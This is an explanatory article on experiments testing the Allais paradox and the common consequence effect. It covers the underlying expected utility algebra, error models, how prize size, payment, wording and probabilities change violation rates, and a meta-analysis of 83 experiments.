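# Experimental evidence on the Allais paradox and the common consequence effect

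## What are people asked to choose, and which answers break the theory?

The Allais paradox is a pair of choices between gambles in which many people give answers that cannot both fit expected utility theory. Under that theory, a person ranks gambles by the utility of each outcome weighted by its probability. Daniel Bernoulli proposed the idea in 1738, and it became central to economics after John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1947 that it follows from a few conditions on a person's preferences. The French economist Maurice Allais thought those conditions were too strict. He devised his two choices in 1952 and published them the next year.

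Allais meant his choice problems as an argument about what a rational person may prefer. Mongin (2019), in *The Allais paradox*, traces how economists came to use them, from the late 1970s, as an empirical test of the theory. Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko, in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, later gathered 83 experiments with a total of 9,152 pairs of answers. The results vary widely and are harder to interpret than they look, because someone whose preferences fit the theory may still tick the wrong box by mistake.

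### The two choices

Allais set his prizes at 100 million and 500 million French francs. The smaller sum was worth roughly $285,000 in 1952, according to Heukelom (2014), in *A history of the Allais paradox*. Many later experimenters used $1 million and $5 million:

| | Safer option | Riskier option |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | **S1:** $1 million for certain | **R1:** 10% chance of $5 million, 89% chance of $1 million, 1% chance of nothing |
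| Second choice | **S2:** 11% chance of $1 million, 89% chance of nothing | **R2:** 10% chance of $5 million, 90% chance of nothing |

S1 and R1 both include an 89% chance of $1 million, called the common consequence. Replacing it with an 89% chance of nothing turns S1 into S2 and R1 into R2.

Allais expected very prudent people to choose S1 and then R2. The statistician Leonard Savage, who defended the theory, understood the appeal of these choices. In the first choice, he wrote in *Foundations of Statistics* (1972), many people do not think a chance at a very large fortune makes up for even a small risk of losing a large one. In the second, the chances of winning are nearly equal, so the bigger prize looks better.

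The trouble is that a preference for S1 commits a person to S2. With u for utility and prizes in millions of dollars:

1. Preferring S1 to R1 means that u(1) > 0.10 u(5) + 0.89 u(1) + 0.01 u(0).
2. Subtracting 0.89 u(1) from both sides leaves 0.11 u(1) > 0.10 u(5) + 0.01 u(0).
3. Adding 0.89 u(0) to both sides gives 0.11 u(1) + 0.89 u(0) > 0.10 u(5) + 0.90 u(0), which is a preference for S2 over R2.

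The steps also work in reverse, so a preference for R1 implies a preference for R2. This holds however cautious the person is, since u can have any shape. Only a person exactly indifferent between S1 and R1 can give any pair of answers without contradicting the theory.

The two choices test the independence axiom, which requires that mixing two gambles, in the same proportion, with the same third gamble not change the preference between them. Suppose a gamble G offers 10 chances in 11 of $5 million and 1 chance in 11 of nothing. R1 is equivalent to an 11% chance of playing G and an 89% chance of $1 million. R2 is equivalent to an 11% chance of playing G and an 89% chance of nothing. S1 and S2 are the same mixtures with $1 million in place of G, so under the axiom both choices depend only on whether a person prefers $1 million or G.

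Mongin points out that this rewriting also assumes people treat a gamble whose prize is another gamble as equivalent to a single gamble with the same overall probabilities. Someone who doesn't could choose S1 and R2 and still accept the independence axiom.

### The same argument with lottery tickets

Savage made the point without algebra. He imagined a lottery with 100 numbered tickets, one of which wins the draw. His own prizes were $500,000 and $2.5 million; with the prizes used here, his table looks like this:

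| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| R1 | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| S2 | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| R2 | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

On tickets 12 to 100, S1 pays the same as R1 and S2 pays the same as R2, so the choice matters only for tickets 1 to 11. On those tickets, S1 pays the same as S2 and R1 pays the same as R2. Anyone who would take a sure million over ten chances in eleven of $5 million should therefore choose S1 and S2. The rule behind this, which Savage called the sure-thing principle, is that an event in which both options pay the same should not affect the choice between them. Savage himself first chose S1 and R2, but switched to S2 after working through the table.

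Unlike a plain list of probabilities, the table places R2's ten winning tickets among the eleven that win under S2, so a reader can compare the two options ticket by ticket. This difference doesn't matter in expected utility theory, but it might affect what people choose.

### Why experimenters compare the two violations

Two choices with two options each allow four pairs of answers:

| Answers | Fits the theory? | Name |
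|---|---|---|
| S1 and S2 | Yes | |
| R1 and R2 | Yes | |
| S1 and R2 | No | Allais pattern |
| R1 and S2 | No | Reverse pattern |

The obvious measure is the violation rate, the share of people in the bottom two rows, but we can learn little from it alone. People who toss a coin for each answer land in each row a quarter of the time, so half of them violate the theory without having any preferences.

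Conlisk (1989) put the $1 million and $5 million version to 236 students, and 50.4% of them violated expected utility theory, almost exactly the rate expected if they had tossed coins. But coin-tossing would have produced the Allais pattern and its reverse about equally often. In the figures that Blavatskyy and colleagues tabulate, 43.6% of the students (103 people) gave the Allais pattern and only 6.8% (16 people) gave the reverse. The common consequence effect is the finding that the Allais pattern is significantly more frequent than the reverse.

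Careless answers can come from mistakes as well as from coin-tossing. *Framing the Allais paradox as a daily farm decision problem* (Finkelshtain and Feinerman, 1997) gives the more general reasoning behind Conlisk's test. Suppose everyone's preferences fit the theory, but each person has the same probability p of making a mistake in each choice, independently. A person who prefers the safer options shows the Allais pattern by getting the first choice right and the second wrong, with probability (1 − p)p. The same person shows the reverse pattern by getting the first wrong and the second right, with probability p(1 − p). These probabilities are equal, and they are also equal for people who prefer the riskier options, so such mistakes should produce both kinds of violation equally often.

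Conlisk's statistic measures how far a sample departs from that balance. Score each person +1 for the Allais pattern, −1 for the reverse and 0 for answers that fit the theory, then divide the average score by its standard error. After some rearranging:

Z = √(N − 1) · (S − ½) / √(1/(4V) − (S − ½)²)

N is the number of people, V the violation rate and S the Allais pattern's share of the violations. For Conlisk's students, N = 236, V = 0.504 and S = 0.865, so Z = (15.33 × 0.365) / √(0.496 − 0.133) ≈ 9.3. If mistakes were the only source of violations and were equally likely in both choices, Z would exceed 1.64 only about one time in twenty.

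Z can be high even when few people violate the theory. Blavatskyy and colleagues point to a laboratory group of 79 in which four people gave the Allais pattern and nobody gave the reverse. Z is 2.04, which is statistically significant, but the theory fits 95% of the group. Z can also be low when many people violate the theory. Finkelshtain and Feinerman note that if half of a population truly preferred the Allais pattern and the other half the reverse, everyone would violate the theory and Z would still be close to zero. Studies therefore need to report both the violation rate and the imbalance between the two patterns.

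### How error can imitate the effect

Conlisk's test assumes that mistakes are equally likely in both choices. Suppose instead that everyone truly prefers the safer options, as the theory allows, but picks S1 90% of the time and S2 only 60% of the time. If the mistakes are independent, 0.9 × 0.4 = 36% of people show the Allais pattern and 0.1 × 0.6 = 6% show the reverse. A sample of 236 such people would typically give a Z of about 8, not far below Conlisk's result, even though nobody's preferences violate the theory. If they picked the safer option 90% of the time in both choices, each pattern would appear in 9% of them.

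The difference between the shares of people showing the two patterns always equals the share choosing S1 minus the share choosing S2, here 90 − 60 = 30 points. Anything that makes the safer option less popular in the second choice will therefore look like a common consequence effect, whether it works through preferences or mistakes.

Whether people make more mistakes in the second choice depends on where the mistakes come from. One common model adds a random amount to the expected utility of each option, so people make more mistakes when two options are close in value. This is a serious problem for evidence from the common ratio effect, another violation that Allais described, in which scaling down both winning probabilities by the same factor changes the choice. The scaling shrinks the difference in expected utility, so mistakes become more frequent. In *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences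 from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks*, McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2024) showed with 900 online participants that noise can produce a common ratio effect even in people without the underlying preference.

This mechanism is less able to explain the common consequence effect. By the algebra above, the difference in expected utility is the same in both choices, 0.11 u(1) − 0.10 u(5) − 0.01 u(0), so the simple model predicts equally frequent mistakes. Something else would have to make the second choice noisier. That is plausible, because a certain million may well be easier to judge than two gambles with low odds of winning.

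Not all randomness produces the imbalance. Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026) explain in *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* that if a person's taste for risk varies from moment to moment but always fits the theory, the chance of choosing the safer option is the same before and after mixing both options with the same third gamble.

### Opposite majorities

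Echenique and Tserenjigmid favour a stricter test, which counts against the theory only when most people choose the safer option in one problem and the riskier option in the other. In the example above, 90% and then 60% choose the safer option, so the test does not wrongly count against the theory. Mistakes could reverse the second majority only if people picked the option they like less more than half the time, which is hard to call a mistake. The two economists prove that the test is unbiased under several standard models of error. Their proofs concern the common ratio effect, but the central idea also applies to the common consequence effect: if people choose the option with the higher expected utility at least half the time, the majority should not switch sides.

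A test that looks for opposite majorities can miss real violations. If 40% of people truly had Allais preferences and the rest preferred the safer option both times, everyone would choose S1 and 60% would choose S2. The majority would choose the safer option both times, so the test would not detect the 40% who violated the theory.

Opposite majorities can also occur when everyone's preferences fit the theory, if people's preferences differ and some make mistakes. Suppose 60% of a group prefer the safer options and 40% the riskier ones. Nobody makes a mistake in the first choice, but in the second, two in five of those who prefer the safer option choose the riskier one by mistake. Then 60% choose S1 and 64% choose R2. Narrow opposite majorities are therefore weaker evidence against the theory than they seem.

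In *Prospect Theory* (1979), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky reported giving 72 subjects a version of the Allais problem with hypothetical payoffs in Israeli pounds. In the first choice, S1 was 2,400 pounds for certain, and R1 was a 33% chance of 2,500, a 66% chance of 2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. The second choice removed the 66% chance of 2,400 from both options, leaving S2, a 34% chance of 2,400, and R2, a 33% chance of 2,500. Large majorities chose S1 (82%) and R2 (83%).

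Mistakes probably can't explain those figures, even if some subjects preferred the safer options and others the riskier ones. Suppose every subject's preferences fitted the theory and nobody erred more than half the time. For 82% to choose S1, at least 64% must have truly preferred the safer options, because at most half of the remaining 36% could have chosen S1 by mistake. By the same reasoning, for 83% to choose R2, at least 66% must have truly preferred the riskier options. Those two shares add up to 130%. With 72 subjects, chance could account for some of the excess over 100%, but probably not all of it.

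The published figures are inconsistent, though. Kahneman and Tversky also reported that 61% of subjects made both majority choices, S1 and R2. In headcounts, 59 people chose S1, 60 chose R2 and 44 chose both. That leaves 15 people who chose S1 and S2, but only 12 people chose S2. When Blavatskyy and colleagues reconstructed the four patterns, they got minus three people for the reverse pattern, R1 and S2. They set that number to zero, which is why their table lists 75 subjects instead of 72.

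They suggest a rounding or reporting error, but rounding looks unlikely because each of the three percentages matches only one whole number of people out of 72. If the totals for the separate choices are right, at least 47 people must have given the Allais pattern. This fits the calculation in *Is the Allais Paradox Due to Appeal of Certainty* (Incekara-Hafalir, Kim and Stecher, 2020) that the theory can account for at most 35% of the subjects. If the 61% is right instead, one of the totals is wrong and 44 people gave the Allais pattern, which is still a clear majority.

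## Does the effect depend on the money at stake and on who is asked?

Allais deliberately chose extreme numbers. Blavatskyy and colleagues point out that he wanted gains so large that the difference between a certain gain and a good chance of one would matter a lot. By 1979 experimenters knew that people often violated the axioms of expected utility theory, but that violations could become much rarer when payoffs and probabilities moved away from the critical values. They also knew that common ratio problems produced more violations than common consequence problems.

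Prizes of $1 million and $5 million are hypothetical and far larger than ordinary laboratory payments. When Conlisk ran a small pilot with real prizes of $5 and $25, only about a tenth of the students violated the theory, compared with half in his main experiment. The pilot had changed both the size of the prizes and whether they were real. But Harrison (1994), in *Expected Utility Theory and the Experimentalists*, reports that violations were almost as rare in a practice round in which the same students only imagined the small prizes. This suggests that the size of the prizes explained the difference.

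### Small prizes, imagined and paid

Harrison nevertheless thought that an experiment tests the theory only if people's earnings depend on their answers enough to make thinking worthwhile. He used Allais's probabilities with prizes of $5 and $20. Choosing the safer option in either problem cost a subject $1.45 on average.

He put the two choices to three groups of 20 students. Seven students (35%) gave the Allais pattern in the group with imaginary prizes, and three (15%) did so in the group whose prizes he paid. In the third group the prizes were points, and each point slightly raised the chance of winning 40 Canadian dollars. Under expected utility theory, people should then maximise their average number of points by taking R1 and R2, however cautious they are about money, and 19 of the 20 students did so.

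Harrison warned that his samples were small. Burke, Carter and colleagues (1996) note in *An Experimental Note on the Allais Paradox and Monetary Incentives* that the drop from seven people to three could easily be due to chance (p = 0.144). They ran a similar comparison with 50 economics students. S1 was $5 for certain, and R1 was a 20% chance of $10, a 75% chance of $5 and a 5% chance of nothing. S2 was a 25% chance of $5, and R2 was a 20% chance of $10. Nine of the 25 unpaid students (36%) violated the theory, compared with two of the 25 who played their chosen gambles for cash (8%). Their test gives p = 0.017. Fisher's exact test, which is better suited to such small samples, gives about 0.04.

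The paid students also answered other questions about imaginary gambles. On these they violated the theory somewhat more often than the unpaid students, though not significantly so, so they were not simply more careful people.

In both experiments, payment affected only the first choice. It reduced the share of subjects who took the certain $5 from 35% to 15% in Harrison's first two groups, and from 32% to 12% in Burke and colleagues' experiment. In the second choice, all 60 of Harrison's subjects took R2, as did 24 of the 25 students in each of Burke and colleagues' groups, so taking the certain $5 in the first choice was nearly equivalent to violating the theory.

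Earlier experiments had found little difference between real and imaginary payoffs. Burke and colleagues suspected that the real payments were too weak an incentive to affect choices. Many of the gambles had equal average payoffs, so a careless answer cost little, and subjects played only one gamble, randomly selected from several.

### A representative sample

A much larger experiment did not find that payment reduces violations. Economists at Tilburg University and University College London put the Allais questions to 1,426 members of an internet panel that represents the Dutch population. They randomly assigned each person to one of three versions: imaginary prizes of €1 million and €5 million, imaginary prizes of €5 and €25, or the same small prizes for real. They then repeated the experiment with 223 students in a laboratory. All six groups saw Allais's original probabilities. The results,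 as Blavatskyy and colleagues tabulate them, were:

| Group | Prizes | People | Allais pattern | Reverse pattern | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel | Millions, imaginary | 401 | 33.9% | 15.5% | 49.4% |
| Panel | €5 and €25, imaginary | 501 | 15.4% | 5.8% | 21.2% |
| Panel | €5 and €25, real | 524 | 18.5% | 7.1% | 25.6% |
| Students | Millions, imaginary | 70 | 28.6% | 7.1% | 35.7% |
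| Students | €5 and €25, imaginary | 79 | 5.1% | 0% | 5.1% |
| Students | €5 and €25, real | 74 | 6.8% | 1.4% | 8.1% |

The economists write that the panel's violation rate for small imaginary prizes was 19.6%. This seems to be a slip, because the test statistic they report for the effect of payment fits a rate of 21.2%.

Shrinking the prizes cut violations by more than half in the panel and by six-sevenths among the students. Violations rose slightly in both samples when the small prizes were actually paid, and the rise in the panel was just significant on a one-sided test (p = 0.047).

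This is hard to reconcile with Harrison's result. His gambles were nearly the same, yet seven of his 20 unpaid students violated the theory, compared with four of the 79 unpaid Dutch students. His unpaid group seems to be the unusual one, possibly because his subjects had just taken part in an auction experiment under the same payment condition, so the unpaid students had already done one task with nothing at stake.

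In the panel, the version with millions also produced opposite majorities, with 54% choosing S1 and 64% choosing R2. With small prizes, S1 did not get a majority. The Allais pattern was still significantly more common than the reverse in all six groups.

### Are people simply unused to millions?

The economists who ran the Dutch experiment suggest that people make more mistakes with millions because they have no experience of such sums. They also found that better-educated people violated the theory less often when the prizes were small, but not when the prizes were in the millions. They take this to mean that education helps only in familiar situations.

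Mistakes that are equally likely in both choices add equally to the Allais pattern and the reverse pattern, so they can explain only part of the difference. In the panel, the Allais pattern was about 18 percentage points more common with the millions than with the small imaginary prizes, and the reverse pattern was about 10 points more common. Unfamiliarity could account for the rest only if it caused more mistakes in one choice than in the other.

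Another explanation, which doesn't depend on unfamiliarity, is that the risky options pay more on average. When the prizes are €5 and €25, R1 pays €6.95 on average, against a certain €5, and R2 pays €2.50 on average, against €0.55 for S2. Few people are so cautious about €5 that they would turn down those odds, and at least 58% of the panel took both risks. Someone who likes certainty more than the theory allows may still take R1 because the extra money outweighs that preference, and their answers would then fit the theory.

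The millions are in the same proportion to each other, but here ordinary caution brings the options much closer together. Consider someone with €100,000 whose utility from winning x million euros is u(x) = 10 − 1/(0.1 + x), a standard way to describe a fairly cautious person. Winning nothing then has a utility of 0, €1 million a utility of 9.09, and €5 million a utility of 9.80. By the algebra in the previous section, both choices depend on whether 0.11 u(1) is greater than 0.10 u(5):

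- With €1 million and €5 million, the comparison is 1.00 against 0.98, so the person slightly prefers the safer options.
- With €5 and €25, the same formula makes the riskier side about four and a half times the safer side.

A slight preference for certainty or a moment's carelessness can change an answer in the first case, but it would take a much stronger preference or much greater carelessness to change one in the second. Violations should therefore become rarer as prizes shrink, even if people understand both sums equally well and their preference for certainty stays the same.

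The Dutch experiment can't separate these explanations, because changing the size of the prizes also changed how attractive the risks were. The finding about education doesn't separate them either. With small prizes, people's choices can fit the theory just because they notice that the riskier options pay far more on average, and education may help them notice. With prizes in the millions, noticing this isn't enough to make a cautious person's choices fit the theory.

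A better test keeps the prizes small and brings the average payoffs close together. If unfamiliarity with large sums causes the effect, it should stay away. In an experiment by Chinn-Ping Fan in Taiwan, the larger prize was 100 New Taiwan dollars, about $6 in 2010 prices. The smaller prize was either 20 or 90. With 20, R1 was worth 27.8 on average against a certain 20. With 90, it was worth 90.1 against a certain 90. Blavatskyy and colleagues give these results, with 202 pairs of answers for each version:

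| Smaller prize | Payoffs | Allais pattern | Reverse pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Imaginary | 13.9% | 16.8% |
| 20 | Real | 4.0% | 7.4% |
| 90 | Imaginary | 17.3% | 17.8% |
| 90 | Real | 27.2% | 10.4% |

The common consequence effect appeared for prizes worth the price of a snack when the money was real and the options had nearly equal average payoffs, so unfamiliarity with large sums can't explain it. The effect was absent when the same prizes were imaginary, so nearly equal average payoffs weren't enough to produce it.

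These figures also suggest why experimenters disagree about payment. The unpaid answers look careless, because violations were common and the two patterns of violation were about equally frequent. Payment may have made people pay more attention to the gambles. When the riskier options were much better, attention led most people to take the riskier option in both choices, as in the experiments by Harrison and by Burke and colleagues. When the options were close, attention may have revealed a preference for certainty. This explanation fits Fan's results, but it does not explain why payment did not reduce violations in the Dutch panel.

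Other experiments support the point about close payoffs. Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden paid 160 students in a version where R1 was worth only about 4% more than S1 on average and the top prize was about $26 in 2010 prices. Of these, 35.6% gave the Allais pattern and 8.8% gave the reverse. Kahneman and Tversky also used two nearly equal prizes. The larger was worth only about $750 in 2010 prices, yet their result was among the strongest on record.

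### Students, traders and everyone else

Most experimenters have recruited students, so their results may not apply to other people if students choose differently. In the Dutch experiment, the students' violation rates were 14 to 18 percentage points lower than the panel's. The panel members answered at home and the students in a laboratory, so the difference may come partly from the setting.

The students weren't clearly less prone than the panel to the common consequence effect itself. With prizes in the millions, the Allais pattern was more common than the reverse pattern by 21 percentage points among the students and 18 in the panel. The panel's additional violations were mostly reverse patterns, which suggests carelessness more than a stronger preference for certainty. Across all 83 experiments, Blavatskyy and colleagues likewise found that students and other people gave the Allais pattern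 about equally often, after allowing for payoffs and other features of the design.

Within the Dutch panel, unemployed people violated the theory more often than people in work, and people with higher household incomes violated it less often. The link with income was strongest when the prizes were real. Holding financial assets was associated with a violation rate about 8 points lower, and having a savings account with a rate about 5 points higher. Gender and age made no significant difference once the economists controlled for the other characteristics. People with financial assets mainly chose R1 and R2, so their lower violation rate may reflect a greater willingness to take a good bet rather than closer adherence to the independence axiom.

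Shikishima, Hiraishi and colleagues (2015), in *Genetic Factors of Individual Differences in Decision Making in Economic Behavior*, gave the original problem to 1,199 Japanese adult twins, with an imaginary ¥100 million in place of $1 million. The Allais pattern was even more common than in the Netherlands, at 49%, and 6% showed the reverse. Participants with higher general intelligence were more likely to choose in line with expected utility theory. This contrasts with the Dutch finding that education made no difference when millions were at stake, though education is only a rough measure of intelligence.

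Shikishima and colleagues compared identical and fraternal twins and attributed about a third of the variation in answers to genes. The rest came from experiences the twins did not share and from considerable measurement error. When 174 of the participants answered again four months later, only 68% of the answers matched. A single pair of answers is therefore a poor guide to what kind of decision-maker someone is, and the true links with education or intelligence may be stronger than measured.

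Haigh and List (2005), in *A simple test of expected utility theory using professional traders*, compared students with traders from the Chicago Board of Trade, who deal with risk every day. *The quantum foundations of utility and value* sets out the gambles, which were small. The first choice was between S1, $7 for certain, and R1, a 20% chance of $10, a 75% chance of $7 and a 5% chance of nothing. The second was between S2, a 25% chance of $7, and R2, a 20% chance of $10. In each choice, the riskier option was worth 25 cents more on average. Each person had an even chance of being paid for one choice or the other.

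Haigh and List concluded that both students and traders showed some Allais behaviour, the traders less often. In the counts that Blavatskyy and colleagues derive, 13 of the 30 students gave the Allais pattern and three gave the reverse. Among the 54 traders, seven gave the Allais pattern and nine gave the reverse. So some traders violated expected utility theory, but as a group they showed no common consequence effect.

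Experience may explain the result, but people who already think in terms of average payoffs may also be more likely to become traders, and $10 probably matters less to a trader than to a student. We also can't infer from this result how traders would choose with a month's income at stake.

### Large prizes that people can win

Most of the evidence comes from experiments with large hypothetical prizes or small real ones. *Testing the Intransitivity Explanation of the Allais Paradox* (Groes, Jacobsen and colleagues, 1999) is the main exception, with a real top prize worth about $1,700 in 2010 prices. The next-largest real prize in the 83 experiments was worth $108.

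Groes and colleagues were investigating something other than payment. They wanted to know whether violations arise because people compare the two options' possible outcomes with each other, and so they varied whether the options' outcomes were linked or independent. The pattern of violations was the same either way, which counts against that explanation. But they used both real and imaginary prizes, and Blavatskyy and colleagues report the two separately:

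| Payoffs | People | Allais pattern | Reverse pattern | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imaginary | 54 | 31.5% | 7.4% | 38.9% |
| Real | 99 | 23.2% | 13.1% | 36.4% |

Real prizes barely changed the violation rate. With real prizes, the Allais pattern's lead over the reverse pattern was 10 points instead of 24, but the groups were so small that this difference could easily be due to chance. The 10-point lead was itself only just significant (Z = 1.68).

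The real stakes may have been smaller still, because Blavatskyy and colleagues classify prizes only as real or imaginary and don't record each subject's chance of being paid. Experimenters who offer large prizes often pay only a few people, chosen at random, and a $1,700 prize that one person in fifty can collect is a much weaker incentive than the same prize for everyone. The riskier option in the first choice was also worth about as much on average as the certain prize. In Allais's own version it is worth far more, so these results are weak evidence of how people would respond to his proportions if the money were both large and real.

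## Does the effect survive changes in the description, the probabilities and the method?

Expected utility theory allows people's answers to change when the prizes change, but not when only the wording of the gambles changes. In *Three Variants on the Allais Example*, Conlisk (1989) found that small changes to Allais's problem greatly reduced the effect.

### Describing the gambles in steps

Conlisk's basic version simply listed outcomes and probabilities, and it produced a strong effect. His three-step version kept the same prizes and overall probabilities but described the gambles in stages. Of the 212 students who answered it, 10.8% gave the Allais pattern and 17.0% gave the reverse.

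The common consequence is hard to see in a plain list of outcomes and probabilities. R2 appears as a 90% chance of nothing, and the reader has to notice that 89 of those 90 percentage points also appear in S2. Describing the options in stages makes the overlap obvious, because it shows that both have the same 89% chance of the common consequence. The choice matters only in the remaining 11% of cases, where it is always between $1 million and G, the gamble with 10 chances in 11 of $5 million.

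The reverse pattern became more common in the staged version, and its lead over the Allais pattern was just significant (Z = −1.70). If the stages had only made people more careful, both patterns should have become rarer. Conlisk's pilot with small real prizes also showed no Allais effect, with two Allais patterns and three reverse patterns among 49 students.

Other experimenters also compared plain lists with stages or frequencies. Paul Carlin's results resembled Conlisk's, but Barry Sopher and Gary Gigliotti still found a large effect. All three used Allais's probabilities and imaginary prizes in the millions, and Blavatskyy and colleagues give these figures:

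| Experimenters | Description | People | Allais pattern | Reverse pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conlisk | Plain list | 236 | 43.6% | 6.8% |
| Conlisk | Stages | 212 | 10.8% | 17.0% |
| Carlin (1990) | Plain list | 65 | 41.5% | 3.1% |
| Carlin (1990) | Frequencies | 142 | 14.1% | 11.3% |
| Sopher and Gigliotti | Plain list | 186 | 55.4% | 3.2% |
| Sopher and Gigliotti | Stages or frequencies | 95 | 44.2% | 9.5% |

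### Splitting one outcome into two

A new description can change people's answers even if it doesn't make the common consequence easier to see. Savage's table, for example, splits S2's 11% chance of winning into a 1% chance and a 10% chance. Weber (2007), in *The effects of losses and event splitting on the Allais paradox*, tested whether the splitting itself changes answers.

Weber gave 174 students gambles with a middle prize of $25,000. A computer adjusted the top prize of the riskier option until each student was nearly indifferent between the two. Weber counted students as showing the Allais pattern if they needed a larger top prize in the first choice than in the second. This method can detect a change in caution even in someone who would have taken the riskier option both times.

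One version split the gambles in the second choice so that the common consequence stood out. Another split them into roughly equal parts that hid it:

| Version | S2 | R2 | Allais pattern | Reverse pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsplit | 11% chance of $25,000, 89% of nothing | 10% chance of the top prize, 90% of nothing | 44% | 12% |
| Common consequence visible | 10% and 1% chances of $25,000, 89% of nothing | 10% chance of the top prize, 1% and 89% of nothing | 30% | 22% |
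| Common consequence hidden | 5% and 6% chances of $25,000, 89% of nothing | 10% chance of the top prize, 45% and 45% of nothing | 28% | 38% |

In the unsplit version, students on average needed a top prize about $15,000 larger in the first choice than in the second. With either split, the difference was small and not significant. The effect can therefore disappear even when people don't see the common consequence.

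Weber suggests that students may simply have noticed that the split S2 offers "more ways to win" and the split R2 more ways to lose. If so, splitting adds a bias towards S2 that cancels the Allais preference without bringing the students any closer to following the independence axiom. The same doubt applies to any experiment in which a table removes the effect.

In another experiment, Weber offered 229 students gambles over gains of $250 or more and over losses of the same size. The effect also appeared with losses, but in the opposite direction, as students took more risk when the safer option was a certain loss.

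### Certainty, or the chance of getting nothing?

Conlisk's displaced version changed the probabilities slightly, so that S1 was no longer certain and every gamble had some chance of each prize. This too greatly reduced the effect. The result is relevant to two explanations of the paradox. One is Kahneman and Tversky's certainty effect, the tendency to give extra weight to a certain outcome. The other is the economist Mark Machina's fanning-out hypothesis, that people become more cautious as the gambles on offer get better.

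Either tendency could produce the Allais pattern, because S1 is certain and the first choice offers much better gambles than the second. A small change in the probabilities removes the certainty but leaves the gambles about as good as before, so if fanning out were the cause, most of the effect should have remained.

Conlisk's third variant tested the two explanations against each other almost directly, and the results favoured the certainty effect. This conclusion assumes that indifference curves, which join equally attractive gambles on a graph of their probabilities, are straight. If they bend, a person's caution can vary along a single curve, which makes it harder to tell whether caution also rises as the gambles improve.

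However, besides removing certainty, the displaced version made it possible to get nothing from every gamble. Among Allais's four gambles, S1 is the only one that always gives a person something. Incekara-Hafalir and colleagues designed an experiment to separate the appeal of certainty from an aversion to getting nothing.

In one experiment, which kept Allais's probabilities but set the prizes at $8 and $10, 96 people chose between a safer and a riskier option under six common consequences: $0, $5, $8, $10, $16 and $20. The safer option is certain only when the common consequence is $8, and it can leave a person with nothing only when the common consequence is $0. Someone drawn only to certainty would therefore choose the safer option only at $8, while someone who only wanted to avoid getting nothing would choose it at every value except $0.

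Thirteen people (14%) gave exactly the answers that fit an aversion to getting nothing, and nobody gave the answers that fit the certainty effect. Random answers would produce each set once in 64 cases. The economists then left out people who said they were indifferent and estimated a model that allowed for mistakes. In this model, 26% of people were averse to getting nothing and none were drawn to certainty.

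They also gave 153 online workers Allais's two choices, with hypothetical prizes in the millions, and a third choice with a common consequence of 8 million. The answers of 20% fitted an aversion to getting nothing, and those of 7% fitted the certainty effect. Random answers would produce each pattern 12.5% of the time, so only the first figure is higher than chance.

The definition of the certainty effect is strict, though, because it excludes anyone who likes certainty but also chooses the safer option at $20. Another of the economists' own experiments fits their explanation poorly. They gave 198 people in Australia versions in which the worst prize was either nothing or $1. When the worst prize was nothing, 21% gave the Allais pattern and 17% the reverse, which was not a significant difference. When it was $1, 24% gave the Allais pattern and 16% the reverse, which was significant (p = 0.04).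 An aversion to getting nothing should have produced the opposite result.

### Probabilities that reverse the effect

Both the certainty effect and an aversion to nothing make S1 more attractive, so neither can explain why some experiments produce mostly reverse patterns. These experiments usually change how R1 divides its risk. Allais's R1 takes 11 percentage points of probability away from the middle prize and gives 10 to the best prize and 1 to the worst. When experimenters divide the probability equally, or nearly so, the effect often reverses. Blavatskyy and colleagues report these examples:

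| Experiment | To the best prize | To the worst prize | People | Allais pattern | Reverse pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starmer (1992) | 10 points | 10 points | 124 | 8.9% | 27.4% |
| Blavatskyy (2013) | 25 points | 25 points | 70 | 4.3% | 44.3% |
| Baillon and others (2016), strongest of four | 20 points | 25 points | 155 | 3.2% | 56.2% |

When the best prize and nothing are equally likely, R1 offers a 25% chance of each and a 50% chance of the middle prize. Removing the common 50% chance of the middle prize leaves S2 with a 50% chance of that prize and R2 with a 25% chance of the best one. Choosing R2 over S2 therefore halves the chance of winning. In Allais's version, it lowers the chance only from 11% to 10%, a difference that Blavatskyy and colleagues think people may ignore when they go for the bigger prize.

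This could explain why the Allais pattern becomes rare, but not why so many people choose R1 and then S2. Someone who simply stopped ignoring small differences in probability would have no reason to violate the theory in the other direction.

An equal division doesn't always reverse the effect. Colin Camerer gave 30 people a version with an imaginary top prize worth about $44,000 in 2010 prices, in which R1 moved 10 points each way. Of these people, 56.7% showed the Allais pattern and 3.3% showed the reverse. Among 20 people offered small imaginary prizes, 30% showed each pattern. The groups were small, but the results suggest that large prizes can outweigh the influence of the probabilities.

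### What makes the effect more likely?

Blavatskyy and colleagues searched a database of published research for experiments on the paradox, followed up the references and reconstructed each participant's pair of answers. Their published article (2022) covers 81 experiments from 29 studies, but the detailed figures here come from the accepted preprint, which covers 83 experiments from 30 studies.

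They used a logistic regression to estimate how six features of an experiment affect the chance that a person gives each of the four pairs of answers. The features are the size of the top prize, whether the prizes are real, how the experimenters describe the gambles, whether the participants are students, how close the middle prize is to the top prize, and how R1 divides its probability.

The table converts their estimates into percentage points. The standard errors in brackets allow for similarities between experiments from the same article. An estimate about twice its standard error or more is statistically significant.

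| Change in the experiment | Allais pattern | Reverse pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Real top prize ten times larger | +10.6 (3.7) | −0.7 (2.5) |
| Imaginary top prize ten times larger | +4.4 (0.9) | −0.5 (1.2) |
| Plain list instead of stages or frequencies | +13.5 (5.3) | −2.3 (2.7) |
| Middle prize rises from, say, 50% to 60% of the best prize | +2.2 (0.6) | +0.5 (0.8) |
| R1 gives the best prize ten times as much probability as the worst, instead of an equal amount | +0.9 (2.7) | −9.9 (3.6) |
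| Students instead of other people | −0.2 (2.7) | +1.2 (3.1) |

The payoff estimates are effects per unit of the natural logarithm of the prize, so a tenfold increase in the prize has an effect 2.3 times the estimate. The preprint mistakenly describes them as effects of a 1% increase, which would be enormous.

The regression also suggests that, at a top prize of $1, real prizes make the Allais pattern 9.8 percentage points less likely than imaginary ones do, but this estimate isn't significant (standard error 6.1). As the top prize grows, the pattern becomes more common faster with real prizes, so the estimates imply roughly no difference at a top prize of about $40. This may be one reason why small experiments comparing real and imaginary prizes have had different results.

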